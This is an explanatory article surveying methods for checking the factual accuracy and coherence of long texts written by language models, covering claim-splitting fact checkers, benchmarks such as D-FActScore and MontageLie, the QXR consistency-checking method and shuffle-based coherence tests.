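A model's score is the average over the texts it writes, leaving out prompts it declines to answer. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the passages in C don't conflict or overlap. Treating claims as equally important means that Mary's becoming queen counts no more than the order of her father's marriages.

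The score also ignores omissions. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary that is largely accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. SAFE partly corrects for this with a second measure, the number of supported claims divided by a target number, capped at 1. With a target of 16, the paragraph above would score 7/16, or 44%, on this measure. But a text can reach the target with trivial claims.

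### How often the labels are right

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared FActScore, SAFE and their own method, BAFE, with human judgement on 786 claims from biographies. The human judgement on each claim was the majority verdict of three people with full internet access.

| Method | Reference | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Minutes per text |
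|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia article | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia article, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checks claims against a single article, which leaves out many facts. Wikipedia's article on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, although the article on the film does, so FActScore counts a true claim about the director as an error. SAFE made more mistakes than BAFE despite searching more. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because its search results were often duplicates or short snippets without enough context.

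SAFE also discards claims that it classifies as irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the criticism that this step removes many checkable claims. A later method, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims, using the surrounding sentences as context, so it needs no separate rewriting step.

Min and colleagues report an error below 2% for their automatic version. This is compatible with 70% agreement because it is the error in a model's average score, measured against annotators who also used only Wikipedia. In an average, false claims that pass and true claims that fail cancel out. One version of their grader came within 0.4 percentage points of the human score for ChatGPT's biographies but was off by 9.9 points for those from PerplexityAI, a service that searches the web. An evaluator can use such a score to rank models, but it gives little assurance about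 any single claim.

Some labels are wrong because the evidence conflicts. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) handles this by treating every claim and every retrieved passage as a statement that may be true or false. A claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and a passage with 0.99. A language model estimates which passages support or contradict which claims, and how strongly. The program then combines these estimates with the starting probabilities to calculate each claim's probability. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with strength 0.8 and another contradicts it with strength 0.9, which gives the claim a probability of 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises it to 0.59.

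Marinescu and colleagues tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are supported with the share of supported claims that are accepted. FactReasoner reached 0.83 with either Llama 3.1 70B or Mixtral 8x22B as the grader, while FActScore reached 0.73 and 0.74 respectively. Most of the gain came from comparing every claim with every passage, since a passage retrieved for one claim often settles another. When each claim was compared only with the passages retrieved for it, FactReasoner scored 0.71 and 0.72, no better than FActScore. Adding links between passages didn't improve the score.

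For 31 claims with three passages each, FactReasoner may need 31 × 93 = 2,883 comparisons, while FActScore needs 31. *EAVer* (2026) tries to reduce redundant work. It finds that checkers often retrieve the same pages for different claims in one text, and it replaces the fixed steps with a single agent that organises the claims, searches and judges.

FactReasoner links claims only through the evidence and does not compare them with each other, so two supported claims can both pass even if the text combines them into something false.

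### Wrong dates, names and numbers

Claim checks work best when the error fits inside one claim and one sentence of the reference contradicts it. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that their annotators had marked as unsupported. The largest group, ten of the 30, had wrong words such as numbers, dates or names. For example, one biography said that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. Another called a baseball player "Pitcher of the Year" instead of "Pitcher of the Week". Counting word sequences would probably detect neither error, because the wrong wording is also ordinary English.

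The other 20 claims show that "unsupported" does not always mean "false". For seven of them, such as one about an actor's donations to charity, the annotators had read the relevant Wikipedia pages and found no mention of the claim. Five were matters of opinion, and the annotators made mistakes on three.

Claim checks can also show where a model is unreliable. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure, which fits the theory by Kalai and colleagues that models make errors on facts that appear rarely in training. Claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones.

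Zhao and colleagues found that the share of supported claims in biographies by GPT-4o fell from 94.5% in texts of about 100 words to 90.5% in texts of about 500. To test whether early errors caused later ones, they changed facts in the first sentence, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let the model continue. After the altered sentence, 91.17% of the later claims were supported, compared with 90.79% after the original. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the decline occurs because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably.

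This differs from the running totals that Sinha and colleagues tested, in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. But claim checks miss some effects of a false first sentence. If the biography later gives Ford's correct age in some year, that claim passes even though it contradicts the birth date at the top.

### What splitting does to the meaning

The score depends on how the splitter divides the text. If it keeps each date together with its event, the paragraph about Mary has six claims instead of eight, and the score falls from 87.5% to 83.3% without any change to the text. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) ran two existing splitters on the same 200 GPT-4 answers. RefChecker, which reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, extracted 5,198 claims, while VeriScore extracted 10,686.

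A language model that splits text into claims can also correct the text by accident. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a biography with the wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty. If the model writes the correct date in the claim, the claim passes and the error doesn't lower the score.

Other changes come from leaving out context. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". If the splitter extracts the claim "France has a population of 64.5 million", a source that includes the overseas departments will contradict it, even though the original sentence is true. Adding context can also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues read VeriScore's claims and found that some contained details not in the original text.

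Relations between facts are even easier to lose. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one does not cause the other. If the splitter drops "because", only the two true claims reach the grader, and the false causal claim is never checked.

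Newer splitters try to keep such relations. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, adds background the text assumes, and then makes each claim concrete enough to check. A language model does all of this automatically, which creates more chances to change the meaning.

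TriQua splits a sentence into a core statement and separately labelled conditions. The sentence about France becomes the core "France has population of 64.5 million" with one label for the year and another for the exclusion. The grader checks the three parts together but scores each one separately. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3. A method that treats the whole sentence as one claim gives it 0, and one that drops the year gives it full marks.

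Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on the same 157 ChatGPT biographies, using Qwen3.5-397B, a 2026 model, to split and label the text. TriQua's score for a biography differed from the human score by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 8.9 for VeriScore. TriQua also had the smallest error with each of the four other models they tried. The gains are small, but the human score was the share of atomic facts that were supported when checked separately, so it didn't directly measure whether a method preserved the relations between facts.

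For short claims, it can be better not to split. On difficult claims that came with their evidence, Qwen3.5-397B had an F1 score of 86.2% when it judged each claim whole, 85.9% when the claims were split with TriQua, and 83.6% with VeriScore. With the smaller Qwen3.5-122B, the gap between judging whole claims and using TriQua grew to four points. When a claim is split, one rejected part is enough to fail the whole claim. If a grader wrongly rejects 3% of true parts, and these errors are independent, it rejects 11% of true claims with four parts.

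### Two people with one name

Wikipedia has articles on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and a figure in American football who died in 1970. When Chiang and Lee gave passages from Wikipedia to Llama 2 13B and asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, the model described one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Each claim in the biography has support in one of the two articles, so its FActScore is 100%, even though no such man existed. As in the even-parity example, the error is only in how the parts are combined.

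This was not an isolated case. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that were each shared by several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. For each name, they gave the models the five most relevant passages and asked for a biography. To score the results, they devised D-FActScore, which adds two steps between splitting the text and checking the claims:

1. Group the claims that a reader without other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
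2. Find the one Wikipedia article that best fits each group, and check all of the group's claims against that article alone.

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People the text draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

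Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which makes individual claims accurate, but it mixed people up more often than Tulu did. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

An automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 for the grouping, ranked the models in the same order but was more lenient. It gave Llama 86.4%, eight points more than the annotators. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may confuse names less often. FActScore would still give a perfect score to any merged biography whose claims all have support somewhere in Wikipedia.

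D-FActScore can catch these errors because the grader reads the whole paragraph before grouping the claims, so it is no longer a purely local test. But its extra steps only address mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee note that it would miss the false "because" in the sentence about Mount Fuji.

### True events in a false order

Without dates and with two events reversed, the paragraph about Mary might read, "Mary I became Queen of England. Then her half-brother Edward succeeded their father." Both events happened, but Edward's reign came first. If the splitter drops "then", both claims pass and the check misses the error in their order.

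FActScore adds up one label per claim, so the order of the claims doesn't affect the score. A true account and a reordered one that contain the same claims get the same score, however capable the model that labels the claims. Min and colleagues warned that FActScore might not suit human-written text with implicit deception.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a benchmark of such deceptions. Its 1,303 items retell true events in a false order, and the grader has to score faithful accounts above the false ones. The items have four difficulty levels, based on the number of inversions, or pairs of events that appear in the wrong order. For example, if the true order is A, B, C, D, the order B, A, C, D has one inversion and D, C, B, A has six. Accounts with fewer inversions are harder to detect because they are closer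 to the true order.

Zheng and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a grader scores a random good text above a random bad one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect grader gets 100%.

| Grader | What it examines | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic claims | 50.45% |
| ROUGE | Overlapping word sequences | about 54% |
| Best sentence-level checker | Sentences | 56.63% |
| gpt-4o-mini | The whole text | 64.23% |
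| DoveScore | Claims and the order of events | 65.25% |

FActScore performed almost at chance, as expected from its formula. The sentence-level checkers did slightly better, perhaps because some sentences mention two events and so contain a little information about their order. ROUGE, which largely ignores sentence order, was also close to chance.

DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, checks the order of events as well as individual facts. It beat the best sentence-level checker by more than eight points. It beat gpt-4o-mini reading the whole text by only one point, about the sampling error for a benchmark this large. At the hardest level, DoveScore fell to 57.87% and gpt-4o-mini was slightly ahead at 59.24%.

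A grader that reads both the source and the full text has all the information it needs, since the source contains the true order and the text contains the false one. The low score of gpt-4o-mini therefore reflects poor reasoning. It was a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2024, and the leading models of 2026 would probably do much better, although there seem to be no published results for them on MontageLie. A better model would not help FActScore in the same way, because the order is lost before the model sees the claims.

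The benchmark doesn't measure how often models make this kind of mistake on their own, because Zheng and colleagues constructed the false accounts deliberately. The merged biographies in Chiang and Lee's experiment, by contrast, came from models that were asked to be accurate.

Claim-by-claim checking can detect a false order of events if the evaluator turns the order into claims. For example, an evaluator can check "Edward VI became king before Mary I became queen" against an encyclopedia. Nine such claims are enough for a story of ten events, because if each event happened before the next, the whole order is right. The splitter has to work out which order the text asserts, which may differ from the order in which it mentions the events. The original paragraph about Mary mentions her accession first, but the word "had" places Edward's before it. Checking pairs of claims can miss some other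 faults, because three or more claims can be impossible together even when any two of them are compatible.

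## Contradictions that appear only in the whole set of claims

Suppose a long report describes a council vote in which every councillor voted either for or against. On three different pages, it contains these sentences:

- Adams and Baker voted on opposite sides.
- Baker and Clark voted on opposite sides.
- Clark and Adams voted on opposite sides.

Any two of the three sentences can be true together. If Adams and Clark voted for the motion and Baker voted against it, both sentences about Baker are true, but the one saying that Clark and Adams voted differently is false. All three cannot be true, because with only two ways to vote, at least two of the three people must have voted the same way.

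A claim-by-claim fact checker would catch this contradiction if its reference listed the individual votes, since at least one sentence must be false. If the reference gives only the result, the checker has nothing to compare the sentences with. Comparing the sentences in pairs doesn't help either. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses this pattern as the smallest case of a general result about sets of claims.

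### Conflicts that need every claim

For any N of at least 3, He and colleagues prove that there is a set of N(N−1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is impossible.

1. Take N items and N−1 labels. For every pair of items, include the claim that their labels differ. This gives N(N−1)/2 claims.
2. Choose any two of these claims. If they have an item in common, give it one label and give the other two items a second label. If they have no item in common, use the same two labels within each claim. Both claims then hold, and two labels are always available because N−1 is at least 2.
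3. All the claims together require N different labels, but there are only N−1.

An example with N = 5 is a report on a one-day conference with five talks and four time slots. The report contains ten claims of the form "Lee's talk and Novak's talk were at different times", one for each pair of speakers. No two of these claims conflict, but the ten cannot all be true, because five talks would need five different time slots.

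Checking larger groups doesn't help in this example, because any nine of the ten claims are consistent. If one claim is missing, its two talks can share a slot and the other three can have one each. The ten claims are a minimal conflict, which is a group of claims that can't all be true together but can be if any one is removed. The three sentences about the councillors are a minimal conflict of size 3, and two different birth dates for the same person are one of size 2.

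He and colleagues also describe a chain of claims in which changing any single claim makes a consistent set inconsistent, or the reverse. It follows the rule

$$z_{i+1} = z_i \oplus x_i,$$

where all values are 0 or 1, and ⊕ gives 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ. For example, z could be the river bank where a ferry starts each day, and x could be 1 if it crosses once that day and 0 if it stays. A report states that the ferry began a 30-day month on the north bank, describes each day in one sentence, and states that it ended the month on the north bank.

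These 32 claims are consistent only if the number of crossings is even, so they have the same structure as the even-parity bit string. Changing "crossed" to "stayed" on any one day therefore changes whether the whole set is consistent. If a grader misses one day, the remaining claims are always consistent, because the ferry could have crossed or stayed that day.

### What it costs to check parts of the set

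An evaluator might divide a long list of claims in half and check each half separately. This finds a conflict only if all the claims involved are in the same half. When 30 claims are divided at random, a conflict between two claims is split across the halves 52% of the time, a conflict among three is split 78% of the time, and the ferry conflict is always split.

Checking every possible group avoids this problem but quickly becomes too expensive:

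| Claims | Pairs | Groups of three | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | about 1 billion |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |

A perfect judge could detect any contradiction with a single check of the whole set, because adding claims never removes a contradiction. But this check can be very hard, since a set of claims can encode any logic puzzle with true/false variables. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the puzzle's size.

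An editor who knows that a set of claims is inconsistent still doesn't know what to change. One natural aim is to keep as many claims as possible. He and colleagues prove that deleting claims restores consistency exactly when the deletions include at least one claim from every minimal conflict. If the deletions miss a conflict, that conflict remains. Conversely, if the remaining claims were inconsistent, they would contain a minimal conflict that the deletions had missed.

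If claims 1, 2 and 3 conflict and so do claims 1, 4 and 5, deleting claim 1 resolves both conflicts. In general, finding the fewest deletions that resolve every conflict is NP-hard, even given a complete list of the minimal conflicts, and that list can be exponentially long. A simple approximation is to keep deleting the claim that occurs in the most remaining conflicts. With m conflicts, this deletes at most 1 + ln m times as many claims as necessary, which is about 3.3 times for ten conflicts.

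### Finding a minimal conflict with QXR

QXR, a method from He and colleagues, searches for conflicts as it needs them instead of listing them all. A language model reads a set of claims and outputs only "consistent" or "inconsistent". An older algorithm, QuickXplain, chooses which sets to submit. Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, developed that algorithm to explain why a list of requirements, such as a customer's wishes for a configurable product, cannot all be met.

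QuickXplain also splits the claims in half, but it keeps one half as background while it searches the other, so it doesn't miss conflicts that cross the split. Suppose there are eight claims, and the three about the councillors are numbers 2, 3 and 7.

1. The judge finds all eight claims inconsistent, so there is a conflict.
2. Claims 1–4 are consistent, and so are claims 1–6, but claims 1–7 are not. Claim 7 is therefore part of a conflict, and the search can drop claim 8.
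3. Claims 1–4 together with 7 are inconsistent, so the search can drop 5 and 6.
4. Claim 7 alone is consistent, and so are 1, 2 and 7. Adding claim 3 makes them inconsistent, so claim 3 is needed and claim 4 is not.
5. Claims 3 and 7 are consistent, and so are 1, 3 and 7, so claim 2 is needed. Claims 2, 3 and 7 are inconsistent on their own, so claim 1 is not.

The search takes 11 questions. Checking all 28 pairs would take longer and find nothing.

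Each question rules out a large part of the remaining claims, so finding a conflict of size k among S claims takes on the order of k log S questions. For three claims among 1,000, k log₂ S is about 30, while there are 499,500 pairs. No method that relies on yes/no answers can do much better, because 1,000 claims contain about 166 million groups of three, and telling that many possibilities apart takes at least 28 answers.

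QXR repeats this search. It runs the judge on the whole set, finds one minimal conflict, deletes a claim from it, and continues until the judge labels the remaining claims consistent. It can also process several groups of claims at once, such as one group per event. It then finds a conflict in every inconsistent group and selects the deletions with the approximation described above.

Restoring consistency doesn't necessarily make a text more accurate. If a biography gives two birth dates, QXR may delete the correct one. He et al. suggest penalizing the deletion of claims from reliable sources more heavily, but they treat all claims equally in their experiments.

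### QXR compared with one question about everything

He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of roughly 30 claims that they assembled from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. VitaminC is based on Wikipedia revisions in which a small edit changes a fact, and each VitaminC set contained two to six contradictory pairs. The FEVER sets combined 14 to 18 supported claims with up to eight false claims and the evidence against them.

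For comparison, they gave the same models all the claims at once and asked for the largest consistent subset. The table gives F1 scores for the claims each method kept.

| Judge | VitaminC, all at once | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, all at once | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.912 | 0.965 | 0.889 | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.915 | 0.960 | 0.907 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.762 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
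| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.837 | 0.981 | 0.897 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.739 | 0.972 | 0.865 | 0.976 |

QXR scored higher in every comparison except one, Opus 4.6 on FEVER. Most of the improvement came from recall, the share of the correct subset that the method kept. When Sonnet 4.5 was given all the VitaminC claims at once, it kept only 62% of those it should have kept, compared with 96% under QXR. He et al. call this over-pruning, because the model detects a contradiction but also deletes many unrelated claims.

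They also tested QXR on RAMDocs, a benchmark of search results that contain conflicting evidence, using sets of 30 text snippets. QXR raised the F1 score of Qwen2.5 32B from 0.845 to 0.920 and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.724 to 0.863. Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher without QXR, at 0.882 compared with 0.870.

The output format may explain part of the difference. In the all-at-once condition, the model had to copy the full text of every claim it kept, while the QXR judge only had to give a one-word verdict, so a model that shortened its list or reworded the claims could lose points even if it had detected the contradictions. Scores also varied a lot between prompts. On part of the VitaminC data, Mistral Large 2 scored 0.710 with a plain prompt and 0.178 when the prompt included worked examples. Sonnet 4 scored 0.958 on the same part with a plain prompt, about the same as its QXR score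 on the full data.

The experiments show that QXR is good at removing a few contradictory claims while keeping the rest, but they barely test whether it finds conflicts like the one between the councillors, which pairwise checks must miss. Every planted conflict in VitaminC is between two claims, so a good judge could find them all by checking pairs. FEVER's conflicts are between a false claim and the evidence against it.

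### When the judge makes mistakes

QuickXplain works correctly only if the judge answers correctly. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) gives a full proof of the algorithm's correctness, which assumes that every answer is right and that adding claims never makes an inconsistent set consistent. A language model used as the judge can violate the second assumption by detecting a contradiction among five claims but missing it in a set of thirty that includes them. If it misses the contradiction in the first question, QXR stops and leaves the set unchanged.

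The opposite mistake leads the search to a conflict that doesn't exist, so QXR deletes a good claim. If the judge gets 2% of its answers wrong, independently of each other, a search with 11 questions has a 20% chance of getting at least one wrong. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer would help if the errors were random. He and colleagues point out that a model's errors may be systematic, in which case it would repeat them, and they suggest using several different models instead.

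With Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, 4.4% of the claims QXR kept on VitaminC still did not belong in the correct subset, which is about one claim per set.

Judges also seem to be worse at detecting conflicts that involve more documents. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, used a language model to write groups of three documents that conflict only when read together. In one example, the Smiths always spend their winter holidays in the tropics, they ski every winter, and they take only one holiday a year, in winter. These statements conflict only if the Smiths don't live near a ski slope. All the models tested, which date from 2024, detected conflicts between two documents more easily than these three-way conflicts. The best result for pairs was 89%.

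Two human annotators also had trouble with three-way conflicts, identifying only 17 of 40, compared with 84 of 100 conflicts of the simpler kinds. But some of the 40 may not have been real contradictions. In one published example, the first two documents are identical, so no third document could make them contradict each other.

The models did worst on contradictions within a single document, where none found more than 46% of them. This is discouraging for checking long reports, although the leading models of 2026 are much stronger.

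Contradictions that depend on counting may be especially hard to detect. Suppose a report on a three-member council states that each councillor voted for at least two of three motions, and that no motion received more than one vote in favour. The first claim implies at least six votes in favour, but the second allows at most three. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that language models struggle with similar problems, in which each formula covers only a few variables but the formulas together fix a total or a parity. It attributes the difficulty to having to work out a global sum from local clues.

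An alternative is to translate the claims into formal logic and use a solver, a program that determines by exact rules whether a set of formulas can all be true at the same time. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system called VERIMED that combines a list of software requirements into one formal model. A language model does the translation, and the solver's answer is reliable only if that translation is. VERIMED therefore translates each requirement several times and checks whether the versions are logically equivalent. If they keep differing, the original sentence is probably ambiguous. The method suits technical requirements better than ordinary prose, which is much harder to formalise.

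### How common larger conflicts are in real text

No one seems to have published a count of how many contradictions in real documents need three or more claims. The closest evidence is from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, in which Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search English Wikipedia for contradictions of 700 facts chosen at random from it. They confirmed 23 by hand, or 3.3%, which is a lower bound because the search can miss some.

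They also classified 331 inconsistent facts. Of these, 54.7% involved numbers, often dates that differed by one year. Another 14.8% were direct logical contradictions, and only 2.7% required a reader to infer the contradiction. This suggests that most known contradictions are simple, but it doesn't show how many claims each one involves. A search that starts from one fact and looks for passages that contradict it is likely to miss cases where no single passage contradicts that fact.

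Collections of known contradictions have the same bias. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) built the 253 examples in *WikiContradict* from Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as inconsistent. They classed 36% as implicit, but every example consists of two passages. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) analysed this collection in *MAGIC* and found that 76% of its examples contain just one conflict, about a single relation between two things.

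Lee and colleagues built a benchmark that includes conflicts a reader can detect only by connecting several facts. For instance, one passage might place the town of Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins, while another states that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. The five models they tested detected such conflicts less reliably than those about a single relation. Across the whole benchmark, the models detected 65% of the conflicts on average but correctly located only 41%.

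The size of a conflict also depends on what the judge already knows. A judge who knows that Tocantins and Mato Grosso are separate states needs only the two claims about the town's location to see the conflict. A judge who doesn't know this also needs the claim that the states share a border.

Formal databases provide some indirect evidence that conflicts tend to involve only a few statements. *Towards Better Response Times and Higher-Quality Queries in Interactive Knowledge Base Debugging* (2016) cites a study of 72 knowledge bases from BioPortal, a repository of biomedical terminology. In 85% of them, the minimal sets of statements that implied an unlisted conclusion contained fewer than four statements on average. Adding a claim that contradicts such a conclusion would create a conflict of fewer than five statements on average. At that size, QuickXplain needs few questions, but pairwise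 checks can still miss the conflict. However, statements in these databases are much more orderly than those in a report, and a report with long calculations or timetables could contain much larger conflicts.

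## Judging coherence passage by passage in stories and long documents

A text can be free of contradictions and still make little sense as a whole. A city guide might move from the city's founding to its bus fares, back to the founding and on to the climate, without a false statement or a clumsy paragraph. Linguists distinguish local coherence, how well a sentence fits the ones around it, from global coherence, how well the parts of a text stick to its main topic. Evaluators have built automatic scores for both, and have tested these scores mostly by damaging good texts and checking whether the scores get worse.

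### From neighbouring sentences to a path through the text

The entity grid, which Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced in 2005, scores local coherence. A program makes a table with one row per sentence and one column per person or thing, and marks which sentences mention each one. Coherent texts tend to mention the same people or things from one sentence to the next, so a model can learn which patterns are normal. A grader can cover more sentences at a time with a sliding window, scoring sentences 1 to 5, then 2 to 6, and so on, and averaging the scores.

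Both methods can miss a slow drift in topic. An essay might start with beekeeping, move to the price of honey and then to food taxes, and end with a history of the tax office. Every step is natural, so every window scores well.

In *BBScore*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead score the path through the whole text. The name refers to the Brownian bridge, a random path that has a fixed start and end and varies most in the middle. They assume that a coherent text is similar, with its main idea prominent at the beginning and end and only limited digressions in between.

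They turn each sentence into a point in an eight-dimensional space, using the language model GPT-2 with a small network on top. They train this network so that the sentences of real articles lie roughly along such paths. Computing the score for a text of T sentences then takes three steps.

1. Draw a straight line from the point for the first sentence to the point for the last. Sentence i has an expected place μ_i on this line, in proportion to its position in the text.
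2. Work out how far the sentence may stray. The allowed variance is v_i = σ²(i−1)(T−i)/(T−1), where σ² comes from the training articles. In a text of 21 sentences, the eleventh may stray 2.3 times as far as the second.
3. Divide the squared distance between the sentence and its expected place by twice the variance, add a term for the variance itself, and average over all sentences except the first and last.

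With s_i for the point of sentence i, this gives

$$B=\frac{1}{T-2}\left|\sum_{i=2}^{T-1}\left(\ln(2\pi v_i)+\frac{\lVert s_i-\mu_i\rVert^2}{2v_i}\right)\right|.$$

A lower score means a more coherent text. The logarithm depends only on position and length, so if two versions of an article have the same sentences in a different order, their scores differ only because of the distances.

The shifting-window form compares each sentence with the line between the sentences w places before and after it, instead of using the ends of the text. With w = 1, the window is three sentences long.

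Although the formula uses the whole text, it gives a story almost the same global score when all its sentences are put in reverse order. The path then runs through the same points in the opposite direction, so its distances from the line hardly change. FActScore similarly ignores the order of events.

### Telling a text from its shuffled copy

No set of texts comes with true coherence scores, so researchers usually check such scores with the shuffle test, which Barzilay and Lapata also proposed. Researchers put the sentences of real documents in random order and record how often the grader scores the original higher than the shuffled version, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

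Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large on newspaper articles and their shuffled copies. After ten minutes of training, it picked out the shuffled copy 97.8% of the time. The researchers doubted that it had learned to judge coherence, because a model trained on shuffled text can learn signs that occur only in shuffled text.

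They therefore proposed allowing only graders that have never trained on shuffled text. They used GPT-2 to calculate the probability of both versions and counted the less probable one as shuffled. If a model's probabilities matched real text exactly, no other grader could do better, because a random shuffle is as likely to turn the first version into the second as the reverse. The medium-sized GPT-2 was right for 91.2% of *Wall Street Journal* articles, 98.6% of legislative bills and 88.9% of stories from the online forum Reddit.

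A fully shuffled text is easy to spot because nearly every transition between sentences is wrong. In a 20-sentence document, a random shuffle leaves about one of the 19 transitions intact. Laban and colleagues made the test harder by shuffling blocks of several sentences and keeping the order within each block. With blocks of five, at most three of the 19 transitions change. In their example, three sentences about two friends who go to a park every day come before three about what each friend drinks. After a swap, each block still reads well, but the reader learns what the friends drink before learning who they are.

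| Accuracy by block size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, newspaper articles | 97.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-2, newspaper articles | 95.3% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-2, bills | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, Reddit stories | 89.5% | 76.9% | 66.1% | 59.1% | 53.8% |

People needed about 40% more time for the larger blocks but stayed accurate. GPT-2's decline suggests it relied on adding up many small surprises at the broken joins. With only three joins, the total is small, and GPT-2 is close to guessing on Reddit stories. Bills may be easier because their clauses have numbers and a fixed layout. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and current models would probably do much better.

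Even with large blocks, the evidence appears where two blocks meet, so a grader that reads two sentences at a time could find it. Larger blocks make bad transitions rarer, and some of these transitions may look like an ordinary change of subject. A grader needs to know what came earlier to detect those.

Sheng and colleagues ran both kinds of shuffle on Wikipedia articles about cities. They also tried a smaller change, reordering only three neighbouring sentences in an article. The table includes Unified Coherence, an older neural model trained directly on pairs of original and damaged texts.

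| Grader | All sentences shuffled | Blocks of ten shuffled | Three neighbours reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 85.7% | 64.7% | 53.0% |
| BBScore | 83.4% | 78.7% | 50.3% |
| BBScore with a trained classifier | 98.9% | 98.5% | 55.2% |
| Unified Coherence | 99.7% | 96.1% | 77.5% |

The entity grid loses 21 percentage points when most transitions stay intact, while BBScore loses only five. But BBScore does no better than chance when three neighbouring sentences are reordered, because a sentence that moves by one or two positions stays about the same distance from a line that spans the whole article. The classifier in the third row combines the global score with shifting windows of several widths, which helps a little. It was also trained on shuffled text, so the objection that Laban and colleagues raised against RoBERTa applies to its 98% result.

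BBScore also depends on the kind of text. When Sheng and colleagues used the network they had trained on city articles to sort other material, including Yelp reviews, into three levels of coherence, they were right 42% to 49% of the time.

### Planted plot holes

Plot holes, such as a character who dies in chapter 2 and is alive in chapter 9, are a more likely fault in generated stories than randomly ordered sentences, which are rare. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) built a benchmark of plot holes from old fairy tales, myths and other short stories.

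To create a plot hole, the program picks a fact from the first act of a story, has a language model rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false, and joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result. The benchmark contains 207 stories with a plot hole and 207 untouched originals, averaging 731 words.

One grader was a model that checks every pair of sentences for a contradiction. It was right 53% of the time and almost never located the fault. Pairwise checks fail here partly because they raise false alarms. "The king sat on his throne" and "The king lay in his grave" contradict each other in isolation, but not in a story where he dies in between.

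Nine English students who read the full stories were right 76% of the time, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model. OpenAI's o1 reached 71%. On a second set of stories, averaging 2,703 words, o1 fell to 61% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 56%. Reasoning longer before answering mostly didn't help. The models often mistook a bluff for an inconsistency, or lost track of which characters were still alive. These were the leading models of early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

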